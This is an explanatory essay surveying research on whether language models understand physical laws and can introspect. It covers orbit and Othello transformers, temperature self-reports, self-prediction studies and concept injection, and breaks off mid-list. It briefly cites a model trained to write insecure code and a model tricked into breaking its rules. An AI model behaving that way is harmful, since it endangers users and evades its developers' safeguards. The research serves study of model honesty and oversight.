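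In the same study, Vafa and colleagues taught both transformers to predict which player had more discs on the board. The trained model was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. Training had evidently given the model useful information about the board, even if it did not rely on the board alone.

The orbit model also did badly on its version of the test. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$, which leaves out distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered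 Newton's law, so the task was possible.

They also tried three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the rest. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Ten values are enough in principle, because the force multiplied by the squared distance is constant within one solar system. The models could surely have stated Newton's law, so they seem to have failed to recognise a case of it. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now old.

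*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the orbit model's failure to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more related than any other two. The model never fully learned which intervals were close together, so it lacked the accurate distances it would almost certainly have needed to find a law that depends on distance.

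Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to make them more robust. With the last 100 positions to go on, a transformer learned Kepler's solution. Linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only the last two positions, the result was reversed, and the force was almost perfectly readable. The mathematics suggests why. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position of a planet of mass $m$ is approximately

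$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \frac{\vec F}{m}(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so a network that sees only two positions has to compute the effect of the force to predict the curve.

This is good evidence that transformers can represent gravitational force under suitable conditions. But Liu and colleagues chose the limit of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. They also relied on probes and did not repeat Vafa and colleagues' test, so we don't know whether their network would apply the force to new problems. The network that had learned ellipses made better predictions, which confirms that accurate prediction alone doesn't show which law a model has learned. That network may still have a kind of principled understanding, though not of gravitation, because an ellipse is a compact rule that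 unites many positions.

### Can a mixture of mechanisms be understanding?

Large models rarely do a task in only one way. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to words such as "plays" and "sport" and favours sports in general, while another responds to the name and favours basketball. The model also uses several methods in parallel for ordinary addition. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of memorised text, shortcuts and general circuits, with little central control over which of them determines the answer.

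One objection is that such a mixture isn't understanding, even if some of its parts would be. For example, researchers studying syllogisms found a circuit that processes the logical form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can outweigh it. As a result, the model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits. Testing it only with sensible premises would lead people to overestimate its grasp of logic.

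The usual reply is that people rely on shortcuts too, and that they are also more inclined to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion. Nor is having several mechanisms a defect in itself. The addition network uses five circles because one would be too imprecise, and all five apply the same rule. The objection therefore applies better to cases where a shortcut overrides the rule than to redundancy in general.

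Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use shortcuts, but think people differ from models because they can notice that a shortcut is misleading them, override it, and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. In the addition network, a penalty imposed by the researchers created the pressure towards a simple rule. Beckmann and Queloz are willing to attribute understanding to models, but because of this difference they would not trust a model as they would trust a person with the same understanding.

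It is unclear how large the difference is in current models. Beckmann and Queloz also thought that models had difficulty finding new principles after training, and cited the ARC puzzles as evidence. That evidence is now out of date, at least for a model that can keep its earlier reasoning, because GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. But we can't tell from the score whether the model finds a compact rule for each game or uses a mixture of partial ones.

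Researchers can partly separate a model's memorization from its reasoning. In 2025 Jack Merullo and colleagues took a language model and removed weights that each mattered for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about text it was given. This suggests that its reasoning did not depend mainly on the same weights as its recitation.

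To show that a model understands syllogisms, for example, researchers therefore need to find the right circuit and learn how often it determines the answer, especially when a shortcut would give a different one. If the model usually follows the shortcut in those cases, it is like the man who commonly misapplies Newton's law.

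## What would count as introspection in a language model?

The network that adds on a circle can't report how it adds, and people often can't report how they reached an answer either. If you ask someone for her mother's maiden name, she usually answers at once, but if you then ask how she found the answer, she can only say that it came to her. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, use this example before turning to questions that people answer much more readily, such as why they like someone or why they took a job. They argue that people often can't observe these causes either, and that their explanations are guesses.

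### How people explain themselves

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the pair on the far left. They said they had based their choice on the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

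Such an explanation is a confabulation, a plausible self-report that does not come from the state or process it describes. The speaker isn't lying. Nisbett and Wilson think people consult a theory about what usually causes a choice like theirs. People mention the fabric because it is a plausible reason for preferring a stocking, while position isn't. The theory is sometimes right, so an explanation can be accurate without coming from introspection.

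If this is correct, a stranger with the same theory should give the same explanations. In another of their studies, subjects memorized pairs of words and then answered questions that the words might influence. For example, "ocean" and "moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Outside observers' guesses about which words would have an effect agreed closely with the subjects' reports of what had influenced them, but not with the words' actual effects.

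People can also fail to notice that their opinions have changed. In an experiment by Daryl Bem and a colleague, subjects wrote an essay against their own view, and their opinions moved towards the position they had argued for. The researchers had a record of the old opinions, but when they asked the subjects what they had thought a week before, the subjects gave their new opinions.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can introspect on the decision itself. A shopper might accurately report that she hesitated between two pairs and then settled on the last, without knowing why the last one seemed better. This defence of introspection is reasonable but narrow, because it doesn't cover answers to "why did you choose that?", which people ask both each other and language models.

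### Three theories of self-knowledge

Philosophers also disagree about what happens when introspection works. Suppose someone asks Maya whether she believes that the last bus has gone.

In one family of theories, she has a second mental state that represents her belief. Some of these theories compare introspection to perception, with an inner sense that scans the mind. In others, the second state is a higher-order thought, which is a thought about her own belief. Peter Carruthers argues instead that she infers her belief much as she would infer a friend's. She might notice, for instance, that she has started looking for a taxi. According to Alex Byrne, she need only consider the bus, not her mind. If she concludes that the bus has gone, she can say that she believes so.

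A model could easily use Byrne's method. If it is asked whether it believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it can retrieve the fact about Australia and answer yes. That would be poor evidence that the model had inspected a belief, although on Byrne's theory people don't inspect their beliefs either. The choice of theory therefore affects what we should require of a model. If people know themselves by inference, a model that draws conclusions from its own text may be doing something similar, but if people have an inner sense, the model would need to represent its own states to do the same.

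### A causal link from state to report

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) gives the least demanding definition. It counts a self-report as introspective if the report accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. This definition fits the view that people know themselves by inference, and it does not address consciousness.

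Not every self-report counts as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It listed six steps and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. A charitable reader could match some of the other steps to real processes. For example, the model said it had chosen rhyming couplets, and the rhymes it had already written did influence the later ones. Comșa and Shanahan still don't count the report as introspection, because by far the best explanation is that the model was imitating what human writers say.

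They then looked for a state that people don't have and so can't have described in the training text as their own. They chose temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. If $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, the sampling program divides every score by the temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 0. The higher-scoring token has a probability of 88% at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 79% at 1.5. A higher temperature therefore makes unlikely tokens more probable. The program divides the scores by the temperature after the model's last layer, so the model can detect the setting only through the tokens that the program has already picked.

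Comșa and Shanahan tested an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, with its temperature set to 0.5 or 1.5. When they asked for its temperature without further explanation, it usually denied having one and sometimes confused the setting with body temperature. When they told it that it was a language model with a temperature setting, it correctly inferred the low temperature from the style of its answer, but at the high temperature it rambled without reaching an answer.

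Finally, they asked the model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its own temperature was low or high. At 0.5 it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", called this simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5 it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", noted the unconventional imagery, and answered HIGH.

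Comșa and Shanahan count these answers as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the style of the sentence and the model produced its report by reasoning about that style. They add that a model could do the same reasoning in a hidden draft, much as people talk silently to themselves. The model was not always right, but they offered the examples to illustrate a concept, not to measure how well the model did.

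### An advantage over outsiders

Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he reads it and correctly says that he has a fever, an internal state has caused an accurate report. He meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition, but hardly anyone would say that he had introspected. The example comes from Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, who propose a stricter definition. Introspection must give information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process of equal or lower computational cost that is available to a third party. With $R$ for reliability and $c$ for computational cost, a process $s$ is introspective if

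$$R(s) > R(q) \quad \text{for every third-party process } q \text{ with } c(q) \leq c(s)$$

The man fails this condition because a nurse could read the thermometer just as well. Song and colleagues want self-reports to have an advantage because we could otherwise use an outside evaluator to check a model's honesty or safety. Self-reports would be useful for these checks if we could learn things from them that the evaluator could not find out as easily.

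They re-ran the temperature study on four newer models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). If the models were detecting their temperature, these instructions should have made little difference to their answers. But all four nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, even when the real setting was the opposite. Three of the four also answered HIGH more often for imaginary creatures than for elephants.

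In a second experiment, Song and colleagues showed all four models each sentence and the instruction that had produced it. A model judging its own temperature straight after writing the sentence did no better than other models that read it, and none did better than chance.

The re-test is good evidence that the models were judging style. It is weaker evidence that they have no special access to their temperature, because a tie at chance doesn't rule out an advantage on a task that at least one model could do. Comșa and Shanahan had chosen Gemini 1.0 Pro because its output varied more with temperature than that of Gemini 1.5, and the newer models' output may have varied too little to reveal the temperature. In principle, a model could have an advantage in judging its own temperature, because its activations at earlier positions reflect which tokens it expected. It could therefore notice that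 the program kept picking unlikely ones, while another model would have to estimate this from the text.

Song and colleagues' definition also leaves unclear what the third party may do. They let the third party prompt the model for a sample of text and judge that. If the third party may ask the model any question, then a model that predicts its own answer has no advantage either, since the third party can ask the question and read the answer. Yet Song and colleagues cite experiments in which trained models predicted their own behaviour as evidence of privileged access, meaning information about oneself that a third party lacks. Their definition seems to need a limit on what the third party may ask.

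### Does a heating system introspect?

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that the light approach counts far too many things as introspection. She criticises, among others, a definition by the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, under which a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. She imagines a smart heating system whose thermostats monitor each room, adjust the temperature together and send updates to the owner's phone. The system monitors, regulates and reports on itself, but nobody thinks it introspects. The human body also regulates sweating and immune responses without introspection.

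Kammerer and Frankish could reply that a thermostat has no mental states to represent. Zakharova answers that the process could be exactly the same if it did have them. If the heating system's readings happened to match a person's moods, that person could "introspect" by checking the readings on her phone.

Comșa and Shanahan can't use the reply about mental states so easily, because they wrote "internal states" to avoid implying consciousness. They could accept that the heating system introspects in their light sense and say that this is harmless as long as nobody infers that it has a mind. But then we would learn very little about a model from being told that it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish can exclude the phone, because they say that a scientist who learns about her own mind by applying a theory to her behaviour or her brain scans is not introspecting. The same rule seems to exclude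 Gemini, which applied general knowledge about temperature to a sentence it had written.

Zakharova also objects that a model judging its temperature from a sentence could be wrong about whose temperature it is judging, because it would reason in the same way about another model's sentence. Many philosophers think that introspection always excludes this kind of mistake. A woman who feels hungry may be mistaken about what she feels, but she can't sensibly wonder whether someone else feels it. Comșa and Shanahan partly anticipated this problem and asked for the sentence and the judgment in a single response. That ensures the model is judging its own sentence, but the judgment still depends on words that anyone could read.

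### Accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognition

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for a model's description of its internal state, and gives examples of reports that fail them:

- Accuracy: the description must be true. A model that claims knowledge it lacks fails.
- Grounding: the description must causally depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model may truthfully call itself a transformer only because its training taught it to say so.
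- Internality: the influence must not pass through the model's earlier output. A model may notice that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules by seeing the strange things it has written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model must register something about its own state before it reports it, instead of merely putting the state into words.

To illustrate the last criterion, suppose researchers stimulate a model's activations so that it is more likely to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", and the next word is "love". The report is true, and it depends on the state by an internal route. It probably meets Song and colleagues' definition too, since an outsider would need a lot of computation to find the state with a probe. But until the model produced the word, nothing in it had represented that it was thinking about love.

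Internality excludes the temperature case. It also excludes any report a model works out in a hidden draft, because the draft consists of tokens the model has already produced. That may be too strict as a definition, since people who talk silently to themselves can surely be introspecting. But the exclusion makes sense for a test, because anyone who could read the draft could draw the same conclusion.

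*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has since adopted the four criteria. Lindsey tested models with concept injection, which means adding a vector for a known concept to the activations and asking whether the model notices an unexpected thought. He acknowledges that he did not show metacognitive representations directly. The question tests for them indirectly, because a model inclined to say "love" after that concept is injected would not answer "yes" for that reason alone.

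### True reports that bypass the state

The obvious way to test grounding is to change a state and see whether the report changes with it. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, explain how this can go wrong. The researcher wants to find

$$\text{intervention} \to \text{state} \to \text{report}$$

but might get the same result from

$$\text{state} \leftarrow \text{intervention} \to \text{report}$$

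In the second diagram, the intervention causes both the state and a true report of it, but the report doesn't depend on the state. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing. For example, researchers might train a model to take risks and find that it now describes itself as a risk-taker. The training may have changed its choices and separately taught it the fact "I take risks". In that case, the model would still describe itself as a risk-taker if it lost its tendency to take risks. Similarly, a hint in the prompt may influence a model's answer and separately cause the model to mention the hint.

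People can also report on their mental states without drawing on those states. A man may read in a popular psychology book that everyone judges dangers by how easily they can remember examples, and then say that he does this too. He is probably right, but he hasn't noticed himself doing it.

Morris and Plunkett know of only one general remedy: choose an intervention that could not plausibly produce a true report except through the state being reported. They thought that Lindsey's experiment did this. A vector for text in capital letters has nothing to do with the idea of an injection, so it seemed unable to make a model say that it had received one. The vector could much more easily make the model talk about capitals, so they found it less informative when a model named the injected concept.

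A reader of their post still found a possible bypass. Imagine a playwright who has bet $1,000 that she can work the word "aardvark" into her play. She writes a scene in which a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether he feels anything. She has the patient say yes so that he can then report seeing an aardvark. A model with an injected concept might likewise answer "yes" because that lets it mention the concept.

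Lindsey then changed the prompt to make the model name a concept of its own choice if it detected no injection. This let the model mention the injected concept without claiming to detect an injection. The results were similar, which makes the playwright's explanation less likely, although Morris and Plunkett now accept that even the yes-or-no answer might not avoid the problem.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

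Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, by which they mean that the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. This goes beyond Lindsey's internality, which rules out reading the answer off the model's own output but doesn't rule out inferring it from the prompt.

An experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues shows why the prompt matters. They took a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and labelled sentences according to where the model's activations fell along it. After seeing some labelled examples, the model labelled new sentences well, apparently by reading its own activations. But one such direction came from a probe trained to separate wrongdoing from innocent behaviour, as in "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" and the same sentence with "loved", so the model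 could have labelled those sentences by judging the behaviour they described, without reading its activations.

Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels before training the probe. The resulting direction was still a real feature of the activations but no longer matched any meaning in the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label. For directions found without any labels, a classifier given only the words' starting vectors, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the model.

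These checks show that the model could have succeeded without privileged access, but they don't show that it lacks such access. Reporting on an arbitrary direction is also a hard test, since we don't expect people to report the combined activity of a random set of their neurons.

The other condition is second-order computation, which means that the report must come from a state that represents something about another internal state, such as that the model's last answer was a guess. A model can have privileged access without meeting this condition. For example, a model asked for the second letter of the answer it would give to some question may work out the answer internally and then report its second letter. An outsider who sees only the question lacks that answer, but the model has used it without representing anything about itself. Models also use their activations to decide whether a film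 review is positive, which isn't usually called introspection.

Singh and colleagues compare the difference to that between ordinary and reflective computer programs. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also get descriptions of those values, such as their types, and act on the descriptions.

We can't tell from a report's accuracy which kind of process produced it. Suppose a simple rule makes a model say "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of its activations is above a threshold. Its reports could be accurate, grounded and internal, and it would pass Lindsey's yes-or-no test. Whether it also meets his fourth criterion depends on whether crossing a threshold counts as registering a fact about oneself. For Singh and colleagues, the rule is not self-monitoring, because it reacts to the activations without representing them as the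 model's own states.

They offer no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They recommend experiments in which the two explanations predict different reports, and evidence from inside the model that a separate process produces those reports. If researchers removed that process, the model should still use the state normally but be unable to report it. The threshold rule would pass this test too, because removing it would stop the reports and leave everything else intact. A process would be more convincing evidence if it represented several things about the same state, such as its strength and whether the prompt had caused it, and if the model used the process for more than answering one question.

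## Can a language model predict itself better than an outsider can?

A model that correctly predicts its own behaviour may not have privileged access, because an outsider who had studied enough of that behaviour might predict it just as well. To test this, researchers record how model A answers many questions, then train both A and a second model, B, to predict those answers. They then ask both models to predict A's answers to new questions. If A predicts its own answers better than B does, it probably has information about itself that B lacks, since both learned from the same examples.

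A might also outperform B because it is better at prediction in general. To check this, researchers can train both models on a record of B's answers instead. If each model predicts its own answers better than the other model does, a difference in general ability can't explain both results.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) compared two models in this way, but only to predict whether answers would be correct. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to apply this design to a model's behaviour more broadly.

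### Predicting one's own answers

In a typical question, the model read the start of a sentence and had to say what the second character of its continuation would be. In other questions, it had to say whether the number it would give was even, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. Binder and colleagues asked for a property of the answer because, if asked for the answer itself, the model could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just answer the question. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the original question separately and compared its answer with the prediction.

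Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Each model then trained on about 30,000 examples from six sets of questions, and the researchers tested it on six other sets. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o predicted correctly.

| | Llama's predictions | GPT-4o's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's answers | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o's answers | 36.6% | 49.4% |

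Llama predicted its own answers much better than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama's answers levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-4 also predicted itself better than other models predicted it, but GPT-3.5's advantage was less than one point.

The models also got better at predicting the probabilities of their own answers, although the training examples included only each model's most likely answer and held no information about these probabilities. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" 70% of the time, so a well-calibrated prediction would give "a" a probability of 70%. On a task of this kind, the average error fell from 23 points before training to 8.7 for models predicting themselves,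 but only to 21.3 for models predicting another model.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training changed GPT-4o's answers but included no examples of self-prediction. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. If the model had only memorized a description of itself in the first round, its predictions should have kept matching the old answers.

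The method failed on anything that depended on a long answer. Models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, the length of their response, or whether their review of a film would be positive. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that DeepSeek-R1 could not detect the length of its own reasoning.

On another task, the models succeeded but had no advantage over outsiders. Llama learned to predict whether it would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" and was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, trained to predict the same thing about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. The training also did not clearly improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

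### Working out the answer silently

A model could predict its own output by running its ordinary computation and using the result. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", it might compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and use the later layers to pick out the second letter, "u". Binder and colleagues call this self-simulation. B can't do the same for A, because B's computation produces its own continuation, which might name a different mountain.

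Self-simulation would explain most of the results. A model whose answers have changed would simulate the new answers, and one that splits its probability between "cat" and "bear" would simulate that split. Self-simulation would fail on a film review because a model can't compute a whole review internally before producing its next token. Simulating the response to "Are you sure?" is also hard, since the model would have to work out its first answer and then its reaction to the user's doubt. Binder and colleagues offer self-simulation only as a hypothesis, and they didn't examine the models' internals to confirm it.

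If they are right, the models do have privileged access, but to very little. A woman who wonders which city she would name if asked may think of Rome and report that it begins with "R". She now knows what she would say, which a stranger could not easily have told her, but not why Rome came to mind. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have no practical use, because anyone who wants to know how a model would answer can ask it. Self-knowledge would be more useful if it revealed the causes of an answer, which a researcher can't learn from the answer itself.

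### A near twin as the outsider

Three of the researchers who re-ran the temperature study had earlier raised another objection to the design. A may predict itself better than B does simply because B was trained on different text and has different tendencies. A's advantage is better evidence of introspection the more closely B resembles A, so the ideal outsider would be almost identical to A.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights. Some were near twins, versions of a model called OLMo that differed only in the random numbers their weights started from. The researchers did not train any of the models to predict themselves. They used pairs of sentences that were nearly the same, one grammatical and the other not, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct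 measure compares the probabilities the model gives to the sentences:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

For the stated measure, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, they asked questions such as which sentence was better English and recorded how strongly the model favoured one reply over the other. They then correlated A's stated preferences with the direct preferences of every model, including A. If $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between A's stated and B's direct preferences, and $s_{AB}$ measures how similar the two models' direct preferences are, their analysis amounts to fitting

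$$r_{AB} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_{AB} + \beta_2 [A = B]$$

The bracket is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. If a model could use its own probabilities to answer questions about a sentence, its answers should match those probabilities better than similarity alone predicts, so $\beta_2$ should be positive.

Song and colleagues found no such effect. The models could answer the questions, since they all chose the grammatical sentence more often than chance. Their answers also matched the probabilities of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones. But a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model, and the correlation between its answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The same was true when models had to choose which of two words better continued a text. Some of these texts were nonsense or random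 strings of words, so there was no correct answer to make all the models agree.

This result is compatible with Binder and colleagues' findings, since their models also predicted themselves poorly before training. It suggests that models can learn to predict themselves but don't do so by default, at least among the open models of 2024 and early 2025. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

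The task may also have been especially hard for a transformer, because later positions can't read the last layer's output, which determines the probabilities. A model judging a sentence in its prompt would therefore have to rely on whatever the lower layers had computed about how likely each word was. Its failure to report probabilities is weaker evidence that it can't report states in its middle layers, which later positions can read.

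### Habits and preferences learned in training

Researchers have also asked models about the tendencies behind their answers. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a habit, such as making risky choices, without describing the habit. The models could then describe it. One trained to write insecure code stated that its code was insecure. Song and colleagues suggest that this could happen without introspection, because the original training text may already have linked unsafe code with statements about producing dangerous code. Training a model to produce the code would then also make it more likely to produce the statements.

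Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by training models to have random preferences. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between flats, which differed in five attributes such as ceiling height. Each attribute got a random weight $w_i$ between −100 and 100, and the decision-maker always took the option with the higher score:

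$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ says how much of attribute $i$ the option has, on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weight is 80 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height, and ignore the other three attributes. A bright flat with high ceilings, at 0.9 and 0.8, scores 72 − 32 = 40. A darker one with low ceilings, at 0.6 and 0.1, scores 48 − 4 = 44, so Macbeth takes the darker flat.

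The training data for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini included 50 choices by each decision-maker but not the weights behind them. In new choices, both models behaved much as those weights required. The researchers then asked each model, in separate conversations, to imagine being Macbeth and report how much weight it gave each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and the weights the model actually used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats can't explain the result.

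With a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual weights. When the models also trained on correct reports for half of the decision-makers, the correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75. The best result Plunkett and colleagues know of for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

The models could not have looked back at their choices, because they made the choices and reported the weights in different conversations. But training may have given GPT-4o a stored description of Macbeth's tastes as well as his way of choosing, and the model may have reported from that description. Two of the same researchers later warned about this problem, called causal bypassing. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected.

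The model seems at least as likely to be relying on a stored description as on present access, because the question is about a character. Anyone who read Macbeth's 50 choices could work out roughly what he likes, and a model may do something similar during training. Singh and colleagues also point out that an outsider could estimate the weights by asking the model to make enough choices, which is how the researchers checked the reports.

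GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from the same choices but ended up with slightly different weights. If each model's reports matched its own weights better than the other model's, that would suggest access to something beyond the shared examples. Another test would change a model's choices by steering, with no further training. A report that depended on the current process should then change too, while a stored description would stay the same.

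After training on correct reports, both models became better at reporting weights for 100 new characters whose preferences they had never learned. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.40 to 0.70. So the training taught them more than the preferences in the examples, but this isn't clear evidence of present access. A model choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean has to rely on its general idea of what he would like, and another model with similar general knowledge might report much the same weights. Without an outsider for comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement is self-knowledge.

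### Predicting labels computed from activations

Some researchers ask models directly about their activations instead of their behaviour. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong et al., 2025) reports the experiment described earlier, in which a model labels sentences according to its own activations. The model did best with the direction that separated moral from immoral behaviour. It did less well with directions found without labels, and worst with those along which its activations varied least. Li and colleagues concluded that a model can monitor only a small part of its activations, which they call its "metacognitive space".

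The controls described earlier, with scrambled labels and input-only classifiers, suggest instead that the "metacognitive space" may consist largely of directions that a reader could guess from the sentences. Singh and colleagues got similar results with a larger Llama model.

Li and colleagues also told models to write sentences that would get a given label, and the models often succeeded. This doesn't require any special kind of control over activations either. If the examples labelled 1 all describe bad behaviour, a model only has to write another sentence about bad behaviour.

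Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, chose a state that is harder to guess from the text. They gave models false suggestions, such as that according to an encyclopedia the capital of France is New York, then asked for the capital. While the model reasoned, they recorded how strongly its activations encoded each of the two answers. To do this, they copied an activation into a separate run of the model on the text "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the "x", and checked whether the continuation mentioned Paris. The "belief dominance" of Paris is the share of activations for which it did:

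$$\text{BD}(g, b) = \frac{1}{|g| \cdot L} \sum_i \sum_\ell \psi(h_i^\ell, b)$$

Here $g$ is the reasoning, $|g|$ its length in tokens, $L$ the number of layers and $b$ the answer. The function $\psi$ is 1 if copying the activation at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ produces a mention of $b$, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers sorted these values into low, middle and high, and gave each model 30 questions with their labels. The model then had to label other questions straight away. Llama 3.3 70B was right about half the time, and Gemma 3 27B slightly less often, compared with 33% for random guessing.

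Singh and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on the same labels. One received only the starting vectors for the subject of the question and the false suggestion, for example "France" and "New York". The other received only those for the true answer and the false suggestion. Neither received the rest of the prompt, including whether the suggestion came from an encyclopedia or an anonymous post. The table gives the accuracies for Llama.

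| Who predicts Llama's labels | Labels for the true answer | Labels for the false suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, from 30 examples | 46% | 54% |
| Classifier: subject and false suggestion | 50% | 55% |
| Classifier: true answer and false suggestion | 49% | 57% |

For Llama, most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For Gemma, the first classifier outperformed the model by eight or nine points. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers used simple properties such as how common a name is, since models retain facts about well-known things more firmly.

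The comparison favours the classifiers, because they trained on 450 questions while the models had 30 examples. The second classifier also received the true answer, which was not in the prompt. So the table shows that an outsider can predict the labels without seeing the model's later activations, but it doesn't show that Llama predicted them in the same way.

The task itself is also a problem, because the labels describe activations during reasoning that the model does not repeat when it gives a label. The model therefore has to predict what state it would be in, much as in the experiments of Binder and colleagues, instead of reporting its current state.

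Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues report two other tests that bear on this dispute. In the first, each model predicted labels computed from its own activations and from the other model's. The researchers used 356 questions on which the two models' values differed, and each model predicted its own labels better. Features of the question that affect both models equally can't explain this, so it is better evidence of privileged access than the original accuracies. But the researchers selected questions on which Gemma's values were extreme and Llama's were close to zero, so part of the advantage could come from each model's general preference for certain labels.

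In the second test, they left the question unchanged and added an activation that encoded the false suggestion. Gemma then predicted a high label for that suggestion on 47% of questions, up from 17%. Activations that encoded something unrelated had little effect, so the prediction depends on what the activations represent. Singh and colleagues reply that a model estimating the label from the names in the question would also change its estimate if its representation of those names were altered. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that ordinary processing of the added content could produce the shift, and that only studying the mechanism could show whether a separate monitoring process is involved.

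## Can a language model detect a change made to its own activations?

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues changed Gemma's predictions about itself by adding an activation, but they didn't test whether it could detect the addition. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this in nine Claude models in 2025. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes his method, concept injection, as "targeted digital neurosurgery". Because the experimenter chooses the change, he can check whether the model reports it accurately, which is rarely possible with a model's other statements about itself.

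### Planting a concept

The experiment has four steps:

1. Lindsey typed "Tell me about" and a word, such as "dust", and recorded the model's activations at one layer, at the last token before its reply. He then subtracted the average of the activations that other words produced at the same place. This left a vector for dust. He made vectors for 50 random words.
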